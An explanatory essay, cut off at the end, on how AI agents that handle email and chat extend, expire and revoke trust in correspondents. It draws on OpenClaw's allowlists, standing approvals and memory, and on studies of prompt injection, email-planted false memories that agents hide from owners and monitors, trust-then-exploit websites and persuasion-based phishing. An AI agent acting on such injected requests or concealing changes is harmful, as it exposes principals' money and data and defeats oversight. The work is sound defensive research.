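# Expiring and revoking an AI agent's trust in the people and agents who write to it

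## Agents that read other people's messages, and what it means to trust a sender

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can send emails or make payments as well as answer questions. Many agents now handle somebody's correspondence. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, describes a common arrangement in which the agent has access to its owner's email account, reads everything that comes in, ignores some of it, drafts some replies for the owner to approve, sends others without asking, and accepts or declines meetings. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it works for and whose instructions it should follow. Anyone else who writes to it is a *correspondent*, including companies and other AI agents. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction in its guidance for its Claude models, between principals and "non-principal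 parties".

Agents trust some senders more than others. They could hardly be useful otherwise, since an invoice from a long-standing supplier and one from a stranger call for different handling. But an agent can keep acting on a sender's messages after it should have stopped trusting that sender. The supplier may have behaved honestly only to gain trust, a thief may have taken over the account, or the person who writes from it may have changed jobs.

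Survey figures on giving agents access to email vary widely. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures found that 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email and 31% to their messaging apps, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. TechRadar does not say which consumers these percentages cover, and they look high for the general public. In the Digital Trust Index that the security company Thales (2026) published in March, only 13% of respondents would let an AI helper read and answer their email, as Playtech's *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală* reports. Such connections are already common inside companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) cites data from Nudge Security, which found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of the organisations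 it monitors and an OpenAI integration in 67%, most often connected to Google Workspace. Most of these integrations began when an employee clicked "allow", and they last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

### What happens when a message arrives

In an invented case, a manufacturing company's purchasing agent has exchanged messages for eleven months with Dana, who manages the company's account at a packaging supplier. Her messages have been correct every time. Deliveries arrived on the dates she gave, the invoices matched the orders, and she once pointed out an overcharge by her own firm. In the twelfth month, the agent receives an email from her address with news that the supplier has changed banks and a request to update the account details before paying the next invoice.

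For each such message, software around the model assembles one long text, the model's *context*. It contains the principal's instructions (say, to match invoices to orders, keep supplier records current and pay what is due), a list of the tools the model may use, perhaps some earlier correspondence, and the email itself. The model generates a continuation of that text. If it writes a message addressed to a tool, a program runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, describes this process. With Dana's email, the model might open the supplier's record, overwrite the account number and send her a polite confirmation in three successive calls, all without anyone at the manufacturing company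 reading the email.

Dana's sentences and the company's instructions thus reach the model in the same form. Teaching slides from UT Austin, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, give the example of a user asking for a summary of an inbox. The user's request and a stranger's email are the same kind of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one context. In older software, a programmer can avoid this problem by passing user input to a database through a parameterised query, which stops the database from ever running that input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no equivalent, because it has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

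Developers do label the parts of a model's input. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs, including any email the agent fetches, have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to follow this order. Anthropic asks for something similar: if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and decide what to do from its principals' guidance. Training gives models a tendency to follow these rules, but they can still fail to. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have it. He would rather designers treated the model as an "inherently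 confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges on their behalf.

An *injected instruction* is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to do something its principal did not ask for. An attack that uses one is called *prompt injection*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, locates the weakness in the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The kind that matters for correspondence is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something the system will later process. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the screening software to approve him for interview. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and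 a misleading message that leads the agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

*Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey by the password-management company 1Password in which 47% of developers said an agent had done something unintended because it obeyed instructions hidden in material it was reading, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The figure does not separate email from the other sources.

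An agent that never acted on what correspondents write would be useless for most office work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) discusses an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Such requests are routine, and the right response depends on whether the department head really did approve. An agent cut off from all outside content would refuse the refund even when she had. OpenAI's *Model Spec* accepts that users often delegate authority without spelling it out. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to build a feature expects it to follow the project's README file.

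The manufacturing company likewise gave its suppliers some authority when it told its agent to keep supplier records current, but it never said how much. Suppliers do change banks, so Dana's email may be the kind of message the company wanted its agent to act on. It may also be an injected instruction, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

### Three beliefs in one word

The agent trusts Dana if it acts more readily on text from her. Whether this trust is justified depends on three separate beliefs. The first is that the message came from the account shown as its sender, and checking this is *authentication*. The second is that the author is honest and competent. The third is that the author is allowed to ask for this particular action. Deciding this is *authorisation*, and it depends on the principal's rules as well as on the author.

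Any of the three can fail while the others hold. Suppose the manufacturing company's finance director is locked out of her work account and approves a payment from a private address. She is honest and has the authority to approve it, but the message did not come from her account, so an agent that checks is right to hold it. Now suppose a contractor who is entitled to submit timesheets sends one from his usual address, claiming six hours he never worked. The account and the permission are in order, but the claim is false, and the company loses the same amount whether he lied or was careless. Finally, suppose a warehouse clerk at the supplier writes from his own account and tells the agent to double the standing order because prices are about to rise. He knows the stock well and may be right about the prices, but he has no authority to commit another company's money.

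The clerk's case is the easiest to get wrong, because it is reasonable to rely on him for facts. Anthropic says Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool but should still treat any instructions in that output as information. An agent can therefore accept the clerk's prices and pass them to the buyer without ordering anything.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw a finer division using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. They extend the theory from disclosures to actions and ask five things about any request: who sent it, who receives the result, whose data or interests it affects, what kind of action it is, and under what authority it would go ahead. For Dana's email, the sender is her account, the recipient is the payments system, the interests are those of both companies, and the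 action is a change of payee. The authority would have to be a rule at the manufacturing company about who may change a payee. The scheme treats dishonesty as a false answer to one of the five questions, such as claiming an approval that nobody gave, rather than as a separate question.

Eleven months of accurate messages are good evidence that the person who wrote them was competent and told the truth about invoices and delivery dates. They are weak evidence about who is writing today. They are no evidence that an account manager may redirect her firm's payments by email, and another eleven months would not change that. *Earned trust* is a greater willingness to act on a sender's requests because her earlier messages proved correct or useful. The risk is that an agent treats this trust as a single quantity, so that trust earned on invoices extends to requests about the bank account. Abdelnabi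 and Bagdasarian expect attackers to exploit this by shaping early exchanges so that a later, larger request seems normal.

### Four ways for good grounds to go bad

Dana may have been dishonest from the start, sending correct invoices for eleven months so that the agent would believe her message in the twelfth. The agent's record of her is accurate, and a check of her account will pass. The agent's mistake is to infer from her past accuracy that she is honest now.

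Someone may also have stolen her account, which is called *account takeover*. The thief can read the old correspondence, copy her tone and reply inside an existing thread. The thief's message also passes authentication because it comes from her account, but the good record was earned by her, not the thief. The same method is common in business email fraud against human clerks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a similar case that doesn't involve a correspondent. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to the page to switch off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask.

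An impersonator poses as Dana without using her account. He registers an address one letter away from hers, forges the sender line, or uses her name and photograph in a chat channel. This works only if the agent's trust is tied to something he can copy. If the agent's notes read "Dana at the packaging supplier is reliable" and nothing links that sentence to a verified address, the agent gives him the trust Dana earned over all eleven months. Of the four, this is the only one that authentication can catch.

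In the last case, nobody has done anything wrong. Dana moved to another team in the tenth month and no longer handles the account. A colleague asks her to pass on the new bank details because the customer knows her, and she does so in good faith, from her own mailbox, without checking where they came from. Her authority to speak for the supplier on this matter has lapsed. The supplier's personnel department knows when it lapsed, but the manufacturing company doesn't.

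The same email could come from a dishonest Dana, a thief in her mailbox, a Dana who has changed teams, or an honest Dana whose firm has changed banks, and the agent can't tell which from its context. The first three cases differ in when the danger began. The *exposure window* is the time from when a correspondent becomes dangerous to when the agent stops trusting her. If a thief gets into Dana's mailbox, the window opens on the day of the theft, which someone could notice. If Dana was dishonest all along, it opened with her first message, and there is no later event to notice.

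### Limits, expiry and revocation

A *limit* restricts what a correspondent's messages can cause, however much the agent trusts her. The company might rule that no email alone can change bank details. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who may give refunds and whom some customers will certainly mislead. The employer uses software to cap the refunds rather than relying on the worker to spot every lie. Such a limit applies even when the agent suspects nothing, so it works against all four versions of the bad email, but it also delays every genuine change of bank.

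*Expiry* ends trust automatically at a set time, after a set task or after a set number of uses, and *renewal* is the check that extends it. Dana's standing might lapse every quarter unless someone calls the supplier on a number already on file and confirms that she still handles the account. That call would have revealed her change of team. It gives little protection against a thief who gains access the day after, because he has nearly a full quarter to act before the next call. And if renewal only checks that her past messages were correct, it will also extend trust in a fraudster who is patient enough to send correct messages until then. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already applies limits and expiry to the agent's own mandate. It proposes a record of the tools the agent may use, the most it may spend and the latest time it may act, and it requires a timer after which the agent stops until someone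 confirms a new mandate.

*Revocation* withdraws trust before it would have expired, in response to new information. For example, the supplier calls to report a break-in, and the company removes Dana's address from its list of approved senders that afternoon. Revocation can close the exposure window sooner than any scheduled expiry, but only after the company learns of the problem. The company also has to remove the trust everywhere it is stored, and an entry on a list is much easier to find and delete than a favourable remark in the agent's memory.

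## Where an agent keeps its trust in a correspondent

If the supplier reports a break-in and the manufacturing company wants its agent to stop trusting Dana, the company may need to check up to four places. Her address may be on an *allowlist*, a list of senders whose messages the agent accepts. Someone may have given a *standing approval*, a permission that the agent applies to later requests without asking again. The agent may have written something about her in its long-term memory, and its message history may hold months of her emails. Each of these is a *trust record*, which is anything that makes the agent treat a correspondent's next message more favourably.

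Ordinary code checks allowlists and approvals, so an entry either matches or it doesn't. Memory and history are text in the model's context, and their effect on its decisions is much harder to predict. OpenClaw has all four. It is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp.

### Allowlist entries

By default, OpenClaw admits new senders through a procedure called pairing. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, it works like this:

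1. An unknown sender writes a direct message to the agent. OpenClaw does not process the message, and replies with an eight-character code.
2. The code expires after an hour. OpenClaw keeps at most three requests pending on each of the agent's chat accounts and ignores any more until one expires or the owner approves it.
3. The owner looks through the pending requests in a control panel or at the command line, checks the sender's ID and approves it.
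4. OpenClaw writes the sender to a table of approved senders in a local database, filed under the chat channel and account. Later direct messages from that sender go through without a code.

The code expires, but OpenClaw documents no expiry for the approved entry, so a sender the owner approved in January can still write to the agent in December unless someone has removed her.

Removing an approved sender takes some effort. OpenClaw's command-line reference page, *Pairing CLI*, has commands for listing and approving pending requests, but none for revoking an approval. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's chat commands includes `/allowlist remove`, which works only if the owner has turned on a setting that is off by default. The owner may also have added the same sender to the configuration file. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* explains that the software merges that list with the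 senders approved through pairing, so deleting a sender from one can leave her on the other. Bugs have made the lists even harder to manage. GitLab's *GHSA-pjvx-rx66-r3fg* (2026) describes one in which an entry meant for one of the agent's accounts could also admit the sender on its default account.

An approved sender can write to the agent directly but does not gain access through group chats. The sender can also use chat commands that control the agent, unless the owner sets up a separate list for commands. If the agent has no command owner yet, approving a sender's code at the command line also makes that sender the owner, who can change the configuration and approve dangerous actions. An employee who set up the purchasing agent this way and approved Dana first would have made her its owner. The control panel avoids this by offering ownership as a separate checkbox.

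Taking Dana off the list doesn't stop her words from reaching the model either. By default, OpenClaw passes on quoted replies, thread history and forwarded text even when the original writer is not on any list, although the owner can restrict this. A colleague still on the list could forward her message about the new bank account. The chat allowlist also doesn't filter email that the agent fetches from its owner's inbox with a mail tool. A list that matches display names instead of account IDs will admit anyone who copies a listed name.

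### Allowlists that carry authority over actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar allowlist with more at stake. Its channels feature, still in research preview, passes messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage into a session running on the user's computer. As Anthropic describes it, Telegram and Discord senders get onto the list through a pairing code much like OpenClaw's, and the software silently drops messages from everyone else. Messages arrive only while a session is open, and the user has to enable the channel for each session. Anthropic's guide gives no expiry for a sender's place on the list.

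Claude Code pauses for permission before certain actions, such as editing a file or running a shell command that could change something. A channel can relay these requests to a phone. In the steps Anthropic sets out for channel developers, Claude Code gives the request a five-letter ID, the channel forwards it to the chat app, and someone there replies yes or no with the ID. The channel turns the reply into a verdict, which Claude Code applies if the ID matches an open request. The request also stays open at the user's terminal, and the first answer counts.

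Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through such a channel can approve or deny the agent's use of tools, and it advises users to list only people they trust with that power. Suppose a developer adds a contractor to the list only so that he can answer questions about a build. If the channel relays permission requests, the contractor can also ask the agent to run a command and then approve it himself.

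Each verdict covers only one action. But the contractor can keep giving verdicts as long as he is on the list, so the developer would have to remove him from it to stop him. Anthropic also tells channel builders to check the sender's ID, not the chat room's, since otherwise anyone in an approved group could send messages into the session.

### Standing approvals

OpenClaw can also ask its owner before it runs a command. The dialog shows the command, the folder it will run in and the full path of the program. In January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, the owner could allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it. "Always allow" runs the command and adds an entry to a stored list of approved programs.

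In an example from the documentation that OpenClaw distributed in June, the owner has approved a search for the word "TODO". The entry for this approval records a pattern for the location of the search program, the command that led to the approval, and the time and text of the latest use. It has no field for an expiry date or for the person whose message led the agent to run the command.

A standing approval can therefore benefit correspondents the owner never considered. Suppose Dana asks the purchasing agent to correct a phone number, and a clerk at the manufacturing company chooses "always allow" for the program that edits supplier records. Months later, an email from somebody else persuades the agent to run the same program with a new bank account number. The clerk sees no dialog because he has already approved the program, and removing Dana from the allowlist would not revoke that approval.

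The stored approval can also be broader than the owner intended. According to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026), this could happen in OpenClaw releases up to late February 2026 when the owner chose "always allow" for a command that ran inside a wrapper, a program that launches other programs. OpenClaw could store the approval for the wrapper instead of the command, which let later commands run without the dialog.

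Some approvals are broad by design. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a proprietary assistant that fixes bugs reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The assistant starts work when a developer adds a particular tag to a bug report. Its development team told the testers from IBM Research that a developer who adds the tag consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But outsiders can write bug reports and comments, and the testers found ways to hide instructions in them that GitHub's normal view does not display. A developer could therefore approve the agent's actions without seeing everything it would read. This consent covers only the current job, whereas an OpenClaw entry stays in force for later jobs.

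OpenClaw's owner can inspect and delete standing approvals fairly easily. The control panel shows when the agent last used each approval, and a command removes an entry. The date of last use helps the owner find approvals that nobody needs any more. It helps less with finding an approval that an attacker is using, because that approval looks active and its entry doesn't include the sender.

### Long-term memory

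OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a long-term memory kept in ordinary text files. One file holds the owner's preferences and relationships, another holds lasting facts and decisions, and daily notes hold more detail. The first two load at the start of a session, while the agent searches most of the daily notes only when it needs them. The model writes many of the entries as it works. A scheduled background process, called dreaming, also moves useful material from the daily notes into the file of lasting facts.

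If that file includes the sentence "Dana at the packaging supplier is reliable", with no expiry date, it will be in the model's context in every new session, whoever is writing. OpenClaw recommends that notes affecting later actions include their source and the conditions under which they expire, but it also warns that memory does not enforce policy. If a note limits trust in Dana to the period before June ends, the model still has to notice in July that the date has passed.

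Outsiders can also plant a lasting false memory in an agent with a single email, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in July in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. In their attack, MemGhost, the attacker knows the general design of such agents but cannot question the target agent or see how it responds. Instead, the attacker trains a small language model against a simulated agent until the model writes emails that work. The real agent then reads one of these emails during a routine check of the inbox.

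To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues built WhisperBench, 108 test cases whose risks include financial loss, harm to health and weakened computer security. Each test inbox contains harmless emails and one from the attacker. After the agent has processed them, the owner starts a new session, without the attacker's email in the context, and asks an ordinary question to which the false memory is relevant. MemGhost succeeds fully only if the agent stores the false memory, gives no sign of this in its visible reply, and later acts in a way that reflects the memory.

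The researchers trained the attack on 52 cases and tested it on the other 56. When the agent checked email in the background on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of test cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against an agent running Sonnet 4.6 and built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a developer toolkit. When the owner asked for the check and could read the reply, the rates were 75.0% for OpenClaw and 48.2% for the other agent. The training made a large difference, since five simpler kinds of malicious email never fully succeeded against either agent.

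These rates would probably be lower for an arbitrary false memory. Zhang and colleagues put the false memory from each of 200 candidate cases directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases where it changed the agent's behaviour. The attack still had to get the memory stored without the owner noticing, but the researchers already knew it could work once stored. The tests also began with the email in the inbox and left out spam filtering and sender authentication. Those checks might stop some strangers, but an email from Dana's stolen account could pass them. None of the five risk categories is specific to beliefs about a sender, so the study is indirect evidence about planting trust in a particular person. It does show that a correspondent can write to an agent's memory without being on any allowlist.

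Existing defences caught few of the attacks on OpenClaw. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed about 92% of them. A monitor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed about 93%, compared with about 40% on the Claude Code SDK agent. When the owner asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the share of attacks that fully succeeded fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude agent. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request mostly made the change visible, and it helps only if the owner reads the report and deletes the entry.

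OpenClaw also considers scanning an unreliable way to catch false memories, and its current design relies on tracking where text came from. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that the software marks a main memory file as untrusted if the agent edits it while handling someone else's message, or after reading tool results from the network. The software then stops loading the file automatically, so one suspicious edit can exclude a whole file of good notes. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this defence, so their results don't show whether it would stop MemGhost.

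### Why a memory can outlast the sender's removal

The allowlist check applies only to incoming messages. Once the company removes Dana, the software blocks her next direct message before it reaches the model, but it doesn't search the memory files for things the agent learned from her. Suppose one of those files contains a false account number she gave for the packaging supplier. A month later, the company's finance clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent uses that number. The allowlist check doesn't catch this because the request came from the clerk, who is entitled to make it.

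The entry may not mention Dana. The model may have rephrased what she wrote, or the background process may have merged it with notes from other conversations. OpenClaw owners can read the files in a text editor and delete any line they recognise as hers. The `memory forget` command can also remove entries that came from sessions with a particular participant, if OpenClaw recorded which session each entry came from. The command does not search for a person's name, and it can miss handwritten notes, paraphrases and copies held by other agents. Some other agents keep memory in a database that is much harder to read than a text file, which makes cleaning up after a stolen account even harder.

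### Message history

Correspondents write much of the message history themselves. Before the model answers Dana's latest message, it may read all her earlier ones, along with its own polite replies. Eleven months of correct invoices can lead the model to trust her even if none of the messages contains an instruction to do so, and the company can't undo that effect by deleting a single entry.

OpenClaw stores history in sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages go into one session by default, so the model can see what Dana wrote while it is answering a freight company. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can write to the agent. Even within one session, the software has to track who wrote each message. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which a message from one of the agent's sessions to another was recorded as if the user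 had written it, so the model could treat it as the user's instruction.

A session continues until the owner resets it, unless the owner has scheduled automatic resets. In April 2026, OpenClaw still reset sessions daily by default, but the current version does not. When the context fills up, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary. Just before doing so, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save important information to memory. In that turn, the agent can save a good opinion of Dana from the history to a memory file without this appearing in the conversation.

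The owner can type `/new` or `/reset` to start a new session without Dana's messages in it. The memory files will still load, and if the owner has turned on recall across conversations, the agent may also retrieve passages from older private sessions. The old transcript stays in storage. Deleting it is a separate step, and OpenClaw ordinarily keeps an archived copy even then.

The table compares the four kinds of trust record in OpenClaw.

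| Trust record | Who writes it | What it changes | How long it lasts | How the owner can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist entry | The software, after the owner approves a code, or the owner in the configuration file | The sender's direct messages reach the model, and by default she can use chat commands | No documented expiry; only the pairing code expires, after an hour | `/allowlist list` and `/allowlist remove`; removal requires a setting that is off by default |
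| Standing approval | The software, when the owner chooses "always allow" | The agent runs matching commands without asking, whoever's message led to them | No expiry field in the documented example | The control panel shows the last use; a command removes the entry |
| Long-term memory | The model, the background process or the owner; a correspondent can influence the text | The text can enter the context in later sessions, whoever is writing | Until someone edits or deletes it | A text editor, or `memory forget` for entries with a recorded source |
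| Message history | Correspondents, the owner and the model | The model reads earlier exchanges before it responds to a new message | Until a reset, which is manual by default; summaries replace older messages | `/new` or `/reset` clears the context; stored transcripts need separate deletion |

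## Correspondents who earn trust and then use it

Dana's eleven months of correct invoices affect the purchasing agent's security only if they change how the model responds to her request in the twelfth month. A direct test would send an agent the same bad request from two senders, one with a good record and one with none, and compare how often it obeys. No published study seems to have done this with a long-standing email correspondent. The closest experiment, from November 2026, used a website instead.

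### A website that helps first

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call Earn-then-Exploit. The target is a coding agent that can write and run programs, search the web and, in these tests, operate a company's business software. A user gives the agent an ordinary office task, and while looking for guidance it finds a website the attacker controls. The first five pages contain real help, and the agent can check each piece itself. For instance, it installs the recommended connector, and the connector works. The sixth page presents a harmful action as the next step of the same job.

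In one case, the agent is processing a travel reimbursement. The company's own approval procedure would pay the employee the next day. On the last page, the attacker says the agent also has to send a travel company a payment confirmation in the finance department's name. The agent can send one, but nobody at the company wants it sent.

The researchers built 56 simulated business environments by combining eight kinds of work, such as IT operations and personnel records, with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files. In one, which is close to Dana's case, the agent is working on supplier payments and the attacker wants it to change the payee's account. The agent could complete every task without the harmful action, and the user's request never mentioned the website. Software on the simulated company's server recorded whether the harmful action took effect, so the results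 didn't depend on the agent's own account.

Each agent had up to two tries at each environment, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if it worked on either try. It succeeded in 71.4% of cases on average, with rates of 85.7% for Codex running GPT-5.5, 67.9% for ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% for QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. When the site offered only real help, no agent took the harmful action.

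Four existing prompt injection attacks averaged between 19.6% and 32.1% in the same environments. Those attacks came with no earlier help, but they also used different wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earned trust. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on two of the agents, varying only the number of helpful pages before the harmful request. They tested their own attack and two of the others: EIA, which fits its instruction to the page it appears on, and EVA, which keeps revising its wording based on how agents react.

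| Attack | Agent | Success with no earlier help | Success after five helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| Earn-then-Exploit | ZCode, GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| EIA | ZCode, GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 32.1% |
| EVA | ZCode, GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Without earlier help, the new attack did hardly better than EIA on Codex, so its wording alone gave it almost no advantage there. After five instances of help, it succeeded in 48 of the 56 environments, up from 14. The other two attacks also gained, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one particular way of writing the last page. The gains varied a lot, though. EIA more than doubled its success on ZCode but succeeded in only five more environments on Codex.

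Frauds against people can take months to prepare, but this one took five correct web pages and a single session. The attacker did need to know a good deal in advance, including how the company's task works, what the agent would search for and which optional features its software has. A dishonest supplier would already know much of what a stranger would have to research.

The attacker also has to get the agent to visit the site. Xu and colleagues tested this separately by putting harmless versions of their guides on the public web. The ZCode agent found the right guide in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43. The test shows that agents will take advice from an unknown site. Because these guides contained no harmful request, it doesn't show how often the full attack would succeed outside the laboratory.

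### How much of the effect is trust

Counting a success when either of two tries succeeds inflates all the success rates, but it can't explain the difference between them. If the tries were independent and every environment equally hard, the 25.0% and 85.7% on Codex would correspond to about 13% and 62% for a single try, and the gap would shrink from 61 percentage points to 49.

Context length is a more serious alternative explanation. An agent that has worked through five pages has a much longer context than one that has read none, and models may follow planted instructions more readily in long conversations, regardless of who wrote the instructions. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of agents in simulated workplaces, tested this on eight finance cases. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 became more likely to follow planted instructions as the conversation grew from 10 turns to 64, with little change after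 turn 40. But the agents also learned more about their colleagues and the team's procedures from the extra turns, so this test doesn't separate length from familiarity either.

The final request may also succeed because it fits the task. After the website has helped five times, the request looks like the sixth step of a procedure that has worked so far, whereas without that help it would be unexpected. An agent might therefore follow it without having formed any view of the website.

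*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ruling out both explanations. It simulates an online shop whose customer-service agent has a written policy and a set of tools. A simulated customer, who cannot see the policy, tries to talk the agent into breaking it. Like Dana, he can ask for things, but the shop decides what he may have. In one version he begins with the forbidden request. In the other he first asks for something unrelated and legitimate, such as naming a person to collect an order. After the agent does it, he asks for something forbidden, such as reissuing a gift-card balance to a new email address.

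The legitimate request raised the average failure rate across six models from 39.3% to 56.3%. The rate rose for every model, by 14 to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant, went from 28.2% to 42.2%. The two requests are unrelated, so the second cannot pass as the next step of the first.

The researchers also checked whether conversation length could explain the failures of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3. The agents failed 57.2% of the time after an honest request, but 39.9% of the time when the customer made the conversation about as long by spreading the attack over more and shorter messages. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the whole policy again just before the attack made almost no difference, so the agents had not simply lost track of the rules. Their failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

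Hashemi Rad and colleagues' failure rates also include cases where the agent resists the forbidden request but then doesn't complete a permitted alternative that the customer accepts. Some of the increase could therefore come from agents that were confused by two tasks in one conversation.

The customer's first request gave the agent no useful information and proved nothing about his honesty, yet it still made the attack stronger. Perhaps an agent that has just agreed to someone's request is more willing to agree again. The coding agents in the website experiment had likewise carried out five of the site's instructions before they reached the sixth. Behaviour that looks like earned trust may therefore come partly from having already complied. Xu and colleagues claim only to have found behaviour that resembles trust.

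Earlier help alone was also not enough. The last page of the attack used five kinds of persuasion: a supposed rule, an apparent shortcut, a warning of loss, a deadline and official-looking branding. The researchers removed these one at a time, presumably leaving the five earlier instances of help in place. Depending on what they removed, success fell from 85.7% to between 12.5% and 29.0% on Codex, and from 67.9% to between 41.0% and 54.0% on ZCode. Without the supposed rule, success on Codex was 12.5%, half the 25.0% that all five kinds of persuasion achieved with no earlier help. So on Codex, the earlier help seems to have made a persuasive request much more effective while doing little for a less persuasive one.

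The attack's success also depended on the model. In the same ZCode program, it succeeded in 67.9% of environments against GLM-5.3-Flash but only 25.0% against the older GLM-5.1. Xu and colleagues observed that the older model did more of its own checks and refused more suspicious steps, while the newer one moved through the helpful pages efficiently and then carried on. They also propose a defence based on who authorised an action rather than how helpful its source has been.

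### A relationship that exists only in the email

An attacker can write as though they had already earned an agent's trust. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) studied this in October with simulated inbox assistants. Each assistant receives one email and chooses an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying, clicking a link or providing information. It can also draft a reply. There is no earlier correspondence, so the attacker has invented any shared history the email mentions.

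Tan and colleagues first tested six models on a sample of phishing emails from older public collections, and the models caught every one. The researchers then used a language model to improve a set of instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping a change only if the new emails did better against the target assistant. They excluded emails that openly tried to override the assistant's instructions, so the attacks had to work by persuasion.

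Across 180 evaluations of the improved emails, the assistants missed the phishing 51 times and complied with the malicious request 21 times. A miss means the assistant did anything other than report, archive, ignore or unsubscribe. A cautious reply that disclosed no information would count as a miss, which is one reason misses outnumber compliance.

Tan and colleagues had another model label the kinds of persuasion in each email, then measured how each kind correlated with failure using the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 for two yes-or-no variables, with 0 meaning no association. Wording that presented the request as part of existing work, or as fulfilling an earlier commitment, had a phi of 0.24 with missed detection and 0.14 with compliance. Friendly wording had a phi of 0.19 with missed detection and almost 0 with compliance. Urgency was negatively correlated with both, at −0.20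 and −0.15 respectively, and appeals to authority were also associated with fewer missed detections.

These associations are weak. They also pool emails that the researchers had adapted to six different assistants, so a kind of wording could look effective merely because it was common in the emails aimed at the weakest one. A follow-up test changed the wording on purpose. The researchers wrote one general set of instructions that favoured the more successful kinds of persuasion, and tried it on GPT-5.4 in three versions:

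- With the original wording, GPT-5.4 detected 25.0% of the phishing emails and complied with 16.7%.
- Without the pretence of continuing earlier work, it detected 58.3% and complied with none.
- With appeals to authority and urgency in place of that pretence, it detected all of them and complied with none.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's detection rate followed the same pattern, rising from 66.7% to 91.7% and then to 100%. The percentages are consistent with batches of about twelve phishing emails, so GPT-5.4's first increase was from three emails caught to seven. That sample is too small to give strong evidence of the effect's exact size, although the full increase from three to twelve is less likely to be due to chance.

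Results with the general instructions varied widely across nine further models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught all the phishing emails in their batch, and Grok 4.6 missed one. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two Qwen models caught fewer than 10% and complied with at least 45%. GPT-5.6 caught all eleven phishing emails but also reported five of the nine harmless ones. A purchasing agent that did this to real suppliers would soon cause more trouble than it prevented.

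Urgency made phishing easier to spot in these single emails, but it helped the attacker in the website experiment. Removing the deadline there cut the attack's success rate on Codex from 85.7% to 21.0%. The models, tasks and attacks all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Perhaps the models treat pressure from a stranger as a warning sign but treat it as useful information when the source has been right five times. If so, a filter tuned on messages from strangers could do worse on messages from established correspondents.

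Even a familiar name can make an agent much more likely to leak secrets. In each of eight cases from *ClawSafety*, an agent's workspace contained five planted secrets, and an email tried to get the agent to reveal them. With the same malicious content, the agent leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name, but only 19 when it gave just their job titles. *ClawSafety* attributes the drop to the agent no longer being able to match the sender to a colleague it knew of. An impersonator who copied a colleague's name would also match.

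### What earlier messages change in the model

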